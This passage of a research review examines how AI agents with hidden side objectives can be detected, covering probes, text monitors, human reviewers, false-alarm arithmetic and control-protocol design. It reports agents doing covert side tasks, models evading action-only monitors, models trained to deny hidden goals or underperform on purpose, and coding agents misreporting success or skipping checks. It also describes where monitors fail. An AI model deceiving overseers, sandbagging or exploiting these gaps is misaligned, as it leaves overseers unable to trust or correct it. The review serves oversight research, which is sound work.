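*Monitoring Monitorability* found no particular reason to worry about trends up to late 2025, but more recent results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two imperfect signs that monitoring may get harder: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Better pretraining increases the first, and reinforcement learning can increase the second. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

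The AI Security Institute has tracked similar properties in models it tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous limit was about six minutes. This makes METR's number-counting failure look more serious, because agents could do increasingly difficult side tasks while leaving only a short answer in the record.

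Recent models also evaded monitors that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did. However, the monitors caught almost every case that required the most complex sequence of actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

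### Reading the model's internal activity

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could detect side tasks in agents' work. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind calculates a score s = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations at one point in the model, and the weights w and constant b are learned from labelled examples.

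Hollinsworth and colleagues did not train their probes on recordings of side objectives, which are scarce. They trained them to recognise statements that a model believes to be false. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, mostly simple conversations, half of which contained a known falsehood. They then turned the search for side tasks into a question about honesty:

1. After each tool call, they add a question to a copy of the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"
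2. They fill in the answer "No" and record the probe's score, then do the same with "Yes".
3. They subtract the second score from the first. If the agent has done something unrequested, "No" is the lie, so the difference should be large.

The subtraction removes anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally. Using the probe doesn't require knowing what the side task is, as long as the model represents the denial as false.

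#### Labelling the steps

Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled each of the agent's actions as serving either the main task or the side task. The onset is the first action that served the side task. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted every step from the onset onwards as positive, and all earlier steps and every step of honest runs as negative.

In the office trace, the onset would be step 5, where the agent reads the payroll file. Steps 5 to 12 would all be labelled positive, although only steps 5 and 11 serve the payroll copy. The test therefore measures whether a monitor can detect that a side task has begun, not whether it can identify the steps that belong to it. A monitor that flagged only steps 5 and 11 would separate the two plans perfectly but have a recall of 25%. A method whose suspicion score falls while the agent returns to the report, as in the pending-set model, would also do badly.

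The side-task instruction is in the agent's context from the start of the run, so a probe might detect only that the agent received it. The negative steps help check for this, because such a probe would also give high scores to steps before the side task begins, and those scores count as false positives.

#### How the probes compared with text monitors

The tests used 700 runs from SHADE-Arena and 3,140 from BashArena, a set of computer administration tasks in which the agent has extensive access to the system. The text monitors read the transcript up to the current step, without the agent's reasoning. The best AUROC scores were close:

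| Test environment | Best probe | Best action-only text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

AUROC averages over all thresholds, most of which would produce far too many false alarms. The differences were larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe for each agent flagged more positive steps than Kimi K3, a large open-weight model acting as a text monitor. The gap was widest when the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, with the probe's recall 25 to 28 percentage points higher.

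Detectors with AUROC scores this close can still differ substantially in recall at a low false-positive rate. If the scores for positive and negative steps followed normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.987 would catch about 79% of positive steps at a 1% false-positive rate, while one with an AUROC of 0.977 would catch about 69%. These figures are illustrative and are not the recall that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured.

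The probes' lead over text monitors is less certain than these figures suggest. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same runs they used to measure recall, so both probes and text monitors might do worse on new data. In SHADE-Arena, the probes had a higher AUROC than the text monitors for only two of the three largest agents. The strongest commercial models might also have been better monitors than Kimi K3, but their providers blocked many of the requests.

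The probes' false-positive rate is also measured per step, whereas METR's 5% is measured per run, so the lower number does not mean that the probes raise fewer false alarms per run. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives could be a problem in practice. In BashArena's long runs, the general question about unrequested actions produced too many, so they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

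A probe's main advantages are that it takes far less compute to run than a large text monitor and doesn't depend on written reasoning. But it requires access to the model's activations, which a company using an agent through a provider's interface usually doesn't have.

#### Identical answers, different goals

Probes can also provide evidence when two traces are identical. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. A model with the goal and one without it can give the same denial, so the text doesn't show which is lying. The probes distinguished true from false denials with an AUROC of at least 0.90 for five models, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the other three.

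One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with users on the free tier. When the model denied having this goal, the probe caught 94% of the lies to business customers, at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona with each group, and that the one for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. A probe can be no more accurate than the model's own beliefs, so checking an agent before deployment could miss an objective that only becomes active later.

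The low AUROC of 0.63 came from a model trained to do badly at mathematics. Further tests suggested that the model may not have believed it had this goal when asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. An overseer might therefore get better results by questioning an agent just after a suspicious action than by asking about its goals in general.

### Human observers

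People also find concealed goals hard to recognise in time. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 participants online and showed each one 15 videos of agents carrying out tasks. Some of the agents' possible goals were beneficial and others dangerous, and participants didn't know which goal an agent had. They could press a "Suspicious" button to notify security, after which they could stop the agent or declare it safe.

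The videos showed five types of behaviour. In three, the agent behaved deceptively, kept its goal ambiguous, or loitered near a dangerous goal. In the other two, the baselines, it took an efficient route. Participants found the first three significantly more suspicious than the baselines, and loitering stayed suspicious longest.

Masters and colleagues found that deception and ambiguity often delayed suspicion, even when the agent was close to a dangerous goal. A late alarm can still leave time to intervene if a deceptive agent takes a longer route, but not if it has almost reached its goal. The experiment was small, with at most 90 viewings of each type of behaviour.

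The participants' job also differed from an overseer's. They knew they were looking for dangerous agents, saw many of them, and had no assigned task to check each step against. A person reviewing the office agent's log would know the agent was assigned a sales report, which should make an unexplained file access easier to interpret. But reviewing hundreds of logs with almost no side objectives might be harder in another way, because the reviewer's attention could lapse.

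### Comparison with recognition theory

Recognition theory predicts that side tasks with a single visible action will be hard to detect. In the cost-based method, the evidence for a side objective grows with the number of extra steps it needs. GPT-5 failed on very short side tasks and succeeded on those with more visible work, which fits this pattern. The AI Security Institute's finding that monitors caught almost every case requiring the most complex actions fits it too.

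METR found no convincing relationship between how long a side task would take a person and how often monitors caught it. METR attributes this mainly to its small and fairly uniform set of tasks, but human working time may also be the wrong measure, because a difficult calculation and an easy one can both end in a single line of text. The number of visible steps that the main task doesn't explain would probably predict detection better, and METR could check this in its existing transcripts.

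Hidden reasoning resembles the unobservable actions that Keren and colleagues studied. When an agent does most of a side task in reasoning that the monitor can't read, the monitor misses most of the plan. We would expect a rise like the one in METR's test, from 52% to 80%, when those steps become visible, although reasoning can also reveal a goal directly, which an ordinary action can't.

The delay before human observers became suspicious also fits the theory, because an agent with extra steps to use for deception can act longer before its actions have to reveal its goal.

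A classical recogniser, however, would be unlikely to make these excuses. Given an accurate model of the password task, a planner would calculate that a vulnerability scan only makes the plan longer, and would count that as evidence that the main task doesn't fully explain the agent's actions. GPT-4o was given the same action but accepted an explanation that didn't work. This was a mistake about what actions do, which classical recognisers avoid only because someone has already described the available actions correctly. They tend to make the opposite error, rejecting the assigned task as an explanation when an honest agent takes a reasonable detour that the model doesn't cover.

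GPT-5 also had the evidence it needed to connect the repeated checks of one phrase, but it failed to do so. The relevant actions were all visible, and they shared a purpose that the main task didn't explain. A plan recogniser looks for this kind of connection, though it would first need a way to represent the agent's commands and the contents of its notes. GPT-4o made a more basic error when it missed the combinatorics problem, since the agent had spent several conspicuous steps on it. Better monitors could correct both errors without more evidence.

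These tests provide little evidence about some of the hardest cases in the theory. Their side tasks generally required something beyond the main task, even if only a line in a file, so the catch rates don't apply to side objectives that need no extra steps. METR's side tasks could also mostly be finished in a few actions, so they didn't test longer objectives spread over several sessions.

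## How many false alarms would such a monitor raise?

Tests of monitors include many runs with side tasks. In ordinary use, almost no runs would have one, so most of a monitor's alarms could be false even if it rarely makes mistakes.

Suppose 10 runs out of 10,000 contain a side objective, and a monitor catches 80% of them. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the rate METR used in its test, the monitor flags 8 of the 10 bad runs and about 500 of the 9,990 honest ones. That makes about 508 alarms, of which only 1.6% are real. The share improves as the false-positive rate falls:

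| False-positive rate per run | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 8 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 8 | 89% |

Even if the monitor caught all ten bad runs, at a 5% false-positive rate the share of its alarms that are real would rise only from 1.6% to 2.0%.

Security researchers have known for decades that even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick ones. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare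 the condition is.

Axelsson then considers a small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. Catching only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate lowers that share to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even when the detector catches every intrusion. Based on studies of operators in power stations and factories, Axelsson suggests that most people would lose faith in a device once about half of its alarms were false.

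It takes a lot of data to show that a monitor's false-positive rate is low enough. METR had roughly 120 honest runs. If a monitor flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 2.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest runs with no false alarms.

### How strong the evidence from one run has to be

The same arithmetic applies to a recogniser that calculates a likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule says that

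odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

If one run in 1,000 contains a payroll copy, the odds that a given run contains one start at 1 to 999. For the full office trace, the cost-based method gave a ratio of about 4 if the agent often wastes steps, which raises the probability of a payroll copy from 0.1% to about 0.4%. For an efficient agent, the ratio was about 200, which raises the probability to about 17%. Even odds require a ratio of 999. Under the cost-based formula, the side objective must add at least three extra steps to reach that ratio if the agent is efficient (b = 3), or eight if it is wasteful (b = 1).

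The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the monitor's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. For the monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and flags 5% of honest ones, the ratio is 16.

A probability of 1.6% is far too low to accuse an agent, but it may be enough to justify a look at the log. If each review took 15 minutes, checking 508 alarms would take 127 hours, or about 16 hours for each side objective among them. That could be a reasonable amount of time to spend on catching payroll theft, but too much for a harmless side objective. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond.

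### Scoring steps instead of runs

A monitor that scores every step has many more chances to raise a false alarm than one that scores the whole run once. Suppose the per-step monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest steps, and its errors are independent. The probability that an honest run of 200 steps raises no flags is then 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%, so the monitor flags about 87% of honest runs at least once. To keep false alarms to 1% of these runs, it could flag only about one honest step in 20,000.

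Real errors probably cluster, which makes this figure too pessimistic. A rate of 1% means an average of two wrongly flagged steps per run, but if these errors came in bursts of ten, the average run would contain 0.2 bursts, and about 18% of honest runs would have a flag. Converting a false-positive rate per step into a rate per run therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

### Adding up evidence over a run

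Instead of raising an alarm at the first suspicious step, a monitor can wait until the evidence accumulates. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The designer chooses a target false-positive rate α for the whole run and a target miss rate β. The monitor then does the following after each step:

1. It divides the probability of the step's score in a run with a side objective by its probability in an honest run, and adds the natural logarithm of this ratio to a running total.
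2. If the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), it raises an alarm.
3. If the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), it accepts the run as honest.
4. Otherwise, it reads the next step.

For example, suppose the monitor simply marks some steps as suspicious. It marks 1% of steps in honest runs and 10% in runs with a side objective. Each marked step adds ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ 2.30 to the total, and each unmarked one adds ln(0.90/0.99) ≈ −0.095. With α = 0.1% and β = 20%, the alarm threshold is ln 800 ≈ 6.68 and the lower threshold is about −1.61. A run in which the monitor marks steps 5, 11, 14 and 20 goes like this:

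| Steps | Marked? | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | No | −0.38 |
| 5 | Yes | 1.92 |
| 6 to 10 | No | 1.44 |
| 11 | Yes | 3.75 |
| 12 and 13 | No | 3.56 |
| 14 | Yes | 5.86 |
| 15 to 19 | No | 5.38 |
| 20 | Yes | 7.69 (alarm) |

If the probabilities are right, at most one honest run in 800 ever reaches the alarm threshold, however long the run is. If a single mark were enough to raise an alarm, the same marks would flag 87% of honest 200-step runs. If 10 of 10,000 runs were bad and the monitor still caught 8 of them with the threshold, at least 39% of its alarms would be real.

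The drawback is that the monitor detects side objectives slowly. In a run with a side objective, the total rises by an average of only 0.14 per step, so it takes around 46 steps to reach the threshold. The office trace would end without an alarm, because marks at steps 5 and 11 bring the total only to 3.65 by step 12. To catch such a short side objective, the monitor would have to give some steps, such as opening the payroll file, more weight than others.

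The lower threshold is also risky because an agent could do its assigned work first and leave the side objective for later. After 17 unmarked steps, the total falls to −1.62 and the test accepts the run as honest. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, a common modification, never lets the total fall below zero and keeps checking steps. This removes the benefit of waiting but raises more false alarms in long runs, because the evidence can start building up at any step.

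#### When steps depend on one another

As with higher criticism, an honest agent's retries would count as separate pieces of evidence. Four marked attempts at one failing command add 9.2 to the total, enough to raise an alarm on their own. The limit of one false alarm in 800 then no longer holds, and the true rate depends mostly on how often honest agents get stuck.

Wald's approach can handle dependence if the monitor calculates each step's probability given the steps before it. A second failed attempt is then unsurprising whether or not the agent has a side objective, so it adds almost no evidence. This requires a good model of how honest agents behave from one step to the next, which a company would have to build from its own logs. The company would also need to estimate how runs with side objectives look, probably from planted examples. A cruder solution is to count a series of retries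 as one step.

### Who checks the alarms

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies monitor the agents they use for their own work. The monitors read transcripts only after the agents have acted, and human reviewers examine flagged cases and decide what to do. GovAI knew of only two companies that had published information about this monitoring, Anthropic and OpenAI.

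*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which staff review about 50. Automated filters and AI-written summaries narrow the flags down to those 50. The reviewers are researchers who specialise in AI control, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's document of that name. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform.

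The filters therefore discard 99.95% of flags, so an outsider can infer little from the monitor's catch rate about how many side objectives reach a person. The real figures for each step aren't public, but as an invented example, if the monitor flagged 80% of bad runs, the filters kept half of those, and reviewers recognised 80% of what they saw, the whole process would catch 32%. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts made to resemble harmful behaviour), but according to GovAI, it doesn't report how many of the flagged attacks get through the later filters. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it did not extensively evaluate the summarisation and human review steps.

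Coverage varies too. The blog post lists sampling rates from every completion for some common agent set-ups to 0.02% for miscellaneous internal traffic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. Wider coverage would presumably produce more flags, and so more work for the filters or reviewers.

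Reviews are too slow to stop a short side objective. The office agent could finish all twelve of its steps in a few minutes, while Anthropic says reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, or within a few days when a model is newly deployed. Urgent cases can be reviewed faster. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began the review three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

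At 50 reviews a week, the 508 alarms from the first example would take about ten weeks to check. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. Checking those flags at the same pace would take nearly two years. A company could assign more reviewers in an emergency, though it is unclear whether that would be enough.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, leaving people time for irreversible or unusual ones. To check whether reviewers are still paying attention, the company can insert known failures into the queue and measure how many they catch. Real side objectives would be so rare that, without this check, a reviewer could miss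 every one for months and nobody would notice.

### How often real agents misbehave

All these calculations depend on how common side objectives are, which nobody has measured. Researchers have measured other misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions. They found severe cases of agents giving a false or misleading account of their success, and of agents weakening or skipping a check on their work without the user's permission. Severe cases of each kind occurred in slightly under 2% of sessions.

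Neither figure measures how often agents pursue side objectives. The agents that skipped checks often seemed overeager to finish the assigned task, and the analysis did not look for a second goal. Almost half of the severe cases of skipped checks came from one user, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit review rules that an agent could break. A language model judged the sessions, so the measurement has its own base-rate problem. If the model had wrongly flagged 1% of sessions, those errors would have made up about half of a 2% result. To reduce this risk, the researchers had a second model challenge every severe finding and reviewed the disagreements themselves.

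Anthropic's search for security incidents suggests how rare some serious events are. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other sources for signs that a model had had internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents the company already knew about. That is roughly one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, although a single incident may involve several transcripts. The search covered a particular kind of incident, so it doesn't provide a base rate for side objectives.

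The coding figures suggest that some "false" alarms would be useful. Suppose that, of 10,000 runs, 10 contain a side objective and another 190 contain a severe case of a skipped check. A monitor flags 80% of both groups and 1% of the remaining 9,800 runs. Of its 258 alarms, only 3% involve a side objective, but 62% involve either a side objective or a severe skipped check, both of which the overseer would want to know about.

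## What do these results imply for deploying and overseeing agents?

A control protocol is a set of rules for safely using an agent that may have unwanted aims. The rules might cover which files the agent can open, which of its steps a monitor reads, and when a person has to approve an action. Recognition research shows which arrangements make goals easier to recognise, and several of them seem to apply to AI agents. However, it doesn't supply a finished protocol, and apparently nobody has tested its design methods on language-model agents with side objectives.

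### Making goals separate early

Keren and colleagues introduced worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) so that designers could reduce it. Goal recognition design means changing an environment so that agents must reveal their goals sooner. In the airport example, a single barrier just in front of the entrance forces every passenger to turn left or right immediately, which lowers the wcd from 4 to 0. Both gates are still six steps away, so no passenger has to walk farther.

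To find such barriers, a computer searches through sets of actions that the designer could remove, starting with single actions and then trying larger sets. It accepts a set only if every goal can still be reached as efficiently as before. It then picks the acceptable set that gives the lowest wcd, or the smallest such set if several tie. The computer can skip any action that isn't in the two plans that share the longest sequence of first steps, because removing it can't lower the wcd. It can also stop adding actions to a set once removing that set makes any goal less efficient to reach, because further removals can't restore the lost efficiency.

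Keren and colleagues compared this pruned search with an exhaustive one, giving each 30 minutes per problem:

| Test | Finished, exhaustive search | Finished, pruned search | Pruned search lowered the wcd | Average reduction when it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 9% | 95% | 21% | 3.45 steps |
| Robot in a grid (IPC-Grid+) | 44% | 85% | 47% | 3.36 steps |
| Delivering packages | 22% | 86% | 14% | 3.46 steps |
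| Spelling words with blocks | 11% | 63% | 9% | 1 step |

The search found useful reductions in some problems but none in most. Keeping every goal as easy to reach as before is a strict condition. A later method by Pozanco and colleagues is orders of magnitude faster because it first generates the agent's best plans and then considers removing only the actions in them, but it can't help when there are no suitable actions to remove.

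An overseer can limit an AI agent's access to what its assigned tasks require. If the office agent's account can't read the payroll file, the three set-up steps no longer lead to a payroll copy, and any attempt to open the file will fail and appear in the log before any harm is done. Narrow permissions also limit the damage from goals that nobody recognises. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that the potential harm grows with the agent's access.

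Sometimes an agent needs broad access, for example because the same agent carries out payroll audits in other weeks. Changing when it gets access can still help. Suppose the company requires the agent to request each file group separately, right after logging in, and refuses later requests. The report now takes 11 steps and the report plus the payroll copy takes 14. An agent with both goals can still leave the copying until last, but it has to request payroll access at step 3, which no efficient report plan does. The effect on recognition is large:

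| | Access to everything | Requests at the start |
|---|---|---|
| wcd | 10 | 2 |
| First step certain to reveal the side objective | 11 | 3 |
| Latest step at which an efficient agent makes the copy | 12 | 14 |

These figures are extrapolated from the airport to an invented office. The rule also breaks the condition that overhead must not rise, since every request adds a step. A bigger problem is that honest agents often discover what they need only after starting. The company could let a person approve late requests, which would make the rule less rigid but give people more work.

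Agents might also learn to request access to everything just in case. A request for payroll access would then be weak evidence of an agent's goal, and the wcd would go back up. The rule therefore works only if the company refuses or questions requests that the task doesn't justify. If it approves them automatically, the list of requests will reveal hardly anything about the agents' goals.

Restrictions can also make recognition worse. Pozanco and colleagues show that removing four moves from a grid like the airport forces every agent to take four steps before it can reveal its goal. The wcd stays at 4 because it measures only the worst case, but agents that used to turn immediately now stay ambiguous for all four steps. A company could make a similar mistake by routing all its agents through one general "fetch finance data" tool, which would make the first steps of every task look the same.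 It should therefore check how early an agent's goal becomes clear in typical runs, as well as in the worst case.

### Putting sensors where goals diverge

In the truck example, one extra sensor reduced the wcd from 8 to 1 because it covered an action that only one of the two jobs required. A company that can't record everything in detail should likewise start by recording the steps that distinguish the assigned task from the side objectives it fears.

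*Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020) uses a rule that could help find those steps. The observer looks for the landmarks that the fewest candidate goals share. Suppose the candidate goals are to produce the report, to produce it and copy the payroll file, and to produce it and delete the backups. Connecting to the shared folder is a landmark for all three, so recording it doesn't help distinguish them. Reading the payroll file and deleting the backups are each landmarks for only one. The paper uses the rule to decide what to check while an agent is acting, but a company could apply it in advance to decide what to log.

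The most reliable sensor often goes off too late to prevent harm. In the pending-set example, the agent looked at the payroll file harmlessly in 4% of runs and copied it in another 1%. Over 10,000 runs, a sensor on reading the file would go off about 500 times, and in about 400 of those cases the agent would not go on to copy it. A sensor on writing the copy would go off about 100 times with no false alarms, but only as the harm occurred. The company could use the early sensor to decide which runs need closer attention and reserve firm action for when the later one goes off.

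Detailed records cost money to store and may contain sensitive data, such as the payroll figures. Sensors chosen for particular side objectives can miss others, so they should supplement a coarse log of all actions, not replace it. The log would at least show that the agent did something the report didn't need.

### Having the agent declare its plan

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still not know how the agent will reach it. In *Plan Recognition Design*, Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017) measure how many steps an observer might have to see before it knows the whole plan. In their football example, a player defends by running and then blocking. To attack, the player either runs and kicks, in either order, or blocks and then kicks. A teammate who sees the player run can't tell whether the player is defending or attacking. If the coach banned the run-and-kick attack, the first action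 would show which plan the player was following, because only a defender would start by running.

Mirsky and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, recognising an agent's plan takes at least as many steps as recognising its goal. In two of their three test domains, the two step counts were always equal, and removing one recipe brought the count for the goal (the worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd) close to its lowest possible value. In other settings, the plan can be harder to recognise than the goal. In the grid that Pozanco and colleagues use, removing one move reveals the goal at the first step, but three moves must be removed to reveal the plan that early.

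An overseer can require an AI agent to write a plan before it starts work. The office agent would declare the ten steps of its report, and the monitor would compare each action with the next step on the list. Reading the payroll file at step 5 would immediately count as a departure. The monitor wouldn't have to list possible explanations or estimate how many steps this agent normally wastes. None of the planning papers tests this on language models, but the comparison is simple enough for ordinary software to do much of it.

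Even an agent with no hidden objective sometimes has to change its declared plan. If the January sales file is damaged, the agent has to look for another copy, and a monitor that stopped it would be a nuisance. The agent could instead submit an amendment, which the monitor checks against the assigned task before the agent continues. This works if amendments are occasional, but the original declaration is not much use if an agent typically revises its plan twenty times in a run.

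A dishonest agent could also include the payroll file in its plan and give an innocent reason. The declaration would still help, because it puts the questionable step on record before the agent acts, and a person can compare that step with the assignment and reject it. Declared plans don't help with a side objective that requires no extra steps, since an honest agent would declare the same plan.

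### Letting the observer act

A monitor that only reads the log has to wait for the agent's next step. In active goal recognition, the observer can look for evidence. Shvo and McIlraith give the example of a suspect fleeing a city centre for the airport, the train station or the bus station. The police have some fixed cameras and one drone. Only the route to the airport passes the library, so they send the drone to the library. If it sees the suspect, they know where to set up their one roadblock.

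Shvo and McIlraith tested the method on 15 problems in each of seven domains. A passive observer saw the agent's actions one by one, while an active observer could also check for distinctive landmarks, for example by inspecting a server's logs. The table shows how much of the trace remained when the observer identified the goal, so higher numbers are better.

| Domain | Passive observer | Active observer |
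|---|---|---|
| Fleeing suspect | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| Network intrusion | 66.3% | 79.4% |
| Air travel | 62.7% | 73.2% |
| Delivering packages | 48.3% | 61.4% |
| Dock-worker robots | 44.1% | 65.9% |
| Grid with locked doors | 40.2% | 51.7% |
| Depots | 37.8% | 52.4% |

The active observer was faster in every domain. Its advantage was even clearer when Shvo and McIlraith cut off observations partway through: the passive observer was left with several possible goals, while the active observer eventually identified the right one.

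These results are probably optimistic for AI agents. The simulated agents followed optimal plans, and the observer's checks took no time. A check could be positive only if the landmark belonged to the agent's true goal, whereas an honest office agent might open the payroll file by mistake. Most importantly, the method assumes that the agent has a single goal. When the observer sees a landmark, it drops the goals that don't need it, so seeing the agent read sales files would rule out the payroll copy. The hypothesis set would have to include both the report alone and the report with the copy, as it did for the cost-based recognisers.

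For the office agent, an active observer could inspect the shared folder after step 5, check who has opened the payroll file, or question the agent. AI companies already do something similar. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with activation probes and a model that reviews the agent's work. The higher levels are an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

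An observer that can act can also do damage. In another test, Shvo and McIlraith allowed the observer to change locks, shut down servers and break vehicles. Where possible, its planner made goals unachievable, which counted as eliminating a hypothesis because an agent can't be pursuing an impossible goal. This would also have wrecked honest work, so they removed every action that could affect a landmark. An automated investigator in a company should also have read-only access by default, with a separate procedure for stopping an agent.

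#### When to look

Checking on an agent takes time from the observer's other work, even when it does no damage. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) studies an observer with its own work to do. In one test, a target walks along a corridor to one of 21 doors and waits there. On each turn, the observer can earn 10 points by working or give up 2 points to see where the target is. It gains 100 points for opening the right door once the target is there and loses 100 for a mistake. In the other test, the observer moves around a map and must find the target at its last stop. Each figure below is an average over 1,000 simulated runs.

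| Observer | Corridor | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Always sees the target, at no cost | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Chooses when to look | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Works and ignores the target | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Helps the target and does no work | 68.1 | 53.3 |

In the corridor, an observer that chose well when to look scored 92% as much as one with free, constant observation. On the map, it scored 98% as much. The corridor observer worked for the first few turns, when the target's position revealed little, then looked, and went back to work if the target was still moving. This suggests that a company could save an expensive monitor for moments when the monitor's result would affect what the company does next, such as just before the agent writes to the shared folder.

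An important weakness of the comparison is that the target waited, so an observer who looked a little late lost only a few points. If an observer checks the office agent a step late, the payroll file has already been copied. Checking at selected moments is therefore safe only if the harmful step can't happen between checks.

#### Acting in time

In *Active Goal Recognition Design*, Gall, Ruml and Keren combine active recognition with changes to the environment by letting the observer block paths while the agent is moving. In their example, a toddler runs towards a sand pit and a tall slide that are in the same direction. A caregiver who steps into the middle of the path forces the child to go left or right, and so learns which one she wants before she reaches the slide.

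Gall and colleagues argue that wcd is the wrong measure here because it doesn't measure how much time is left after recognition. In one of their examples, one goal is three steps away and another is four. Some routes hide the agent's goal for three steps, but the observer can intervene to make either goal clear after one step on every route. Both interventions save the same number of steps, but without one, the agent may reach the nearer goal by the time the observer recognizes it. Gall and colleagues therefore measure the share of the plan that the agent has completed before recognition. Intervening for the nearer goal reduces this share by an average of a third of the plan, compared with a quarter for the farther goal, so the observer should intervene for the nearer goal first.

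The rule about access requests in the office example looks even better by this measure. Without the rule, an efficient agent that leaves the payroll copy until last can complete 11 of its 12 steps (92%) by the time it reveals the side objective, compared with 3 of 14 (21%) with the rule.

The observer also needs time to intervene. In another example, the observer can't reach the best blocking point before the agent does, so the right choice is a less effective block further along. Likewise, a monitor that takes 20 seconds to judge a step will fall ten steps behind an agent that acts every two seconds. Unlike the caregiver, software can pause the agent while the monitor catches up.

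Gall and colleagues find the best intervention by simulating every sequence of moves, and the running time grows exponentially with plan length. Their experiments searched only to a depth of five. Their measure is probably more useful for AI agents than their algorithm, since a company can calculate from old traces how much of the work remained when each goal became clear.

### Holding irreversible steps

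Monitoring is most valuable if it can stop an agent before it causes harm. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes this use as a core approach. Alarms alone may be too slow, since the run in the OpenAI incident continued for hours after a person began reviewing it. If the software automatically holds certain actions, such as sending an email outside the company, safety no longer depends on how quickly someone reacts.

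An efficient agent's goal is clear once it has taken more steps than the wcd. The theory therefore suggests a cautious rule that would hold irreversible steps until the trace has passed that point, and release them only if the goal still consistent with the trace is the assigned one.

Taken literally, this rule would block honest work. In the original office task, the wcd equals the length of the whole report, so an honest run would never get past that point and its emails would never go out. To solve this, the company can have its software hold the emails in an outbox until the agent finishes, then withdraw the agent's access and check the complete trace before sending them. The agent can't add a payroll copy after losing access, so a trace with only the ten report steps is no longer ambiguous. If the agent had to request access at the start, the emails could go out earlier, because the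 goals would be distinguishable by step 3.

Real agents waste steps, and allowing for just two wasted steps was enough to hide the entire payroll copy from the strict test. The check before release therefore has to use probabilities as well, and the expected-cost calculation suits it. A 1% chance of a payroll copy may not justify interrupting an agent that is merging sales files, but it may justify a closer look at an email that can't be recalled once sent.

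These holds delay the agent's work, and each one that needs a person adds to an already long queue of alarms. Some irreversible steps also can't wait until the end, because some tasks depend on the reply to an email or the result of a payment. To shorten the queue, the company could hold fewer types of action. For example, files meant for the shared folder could go into a private staging area until the check is finished, so that the agent's save is reversible and doesn't need approval at that moment.

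A hold does nothing about a side objective that the assigned email itself achieves, such as recommending a supplier the agent secretly favours.

### Agents that anticipate the design

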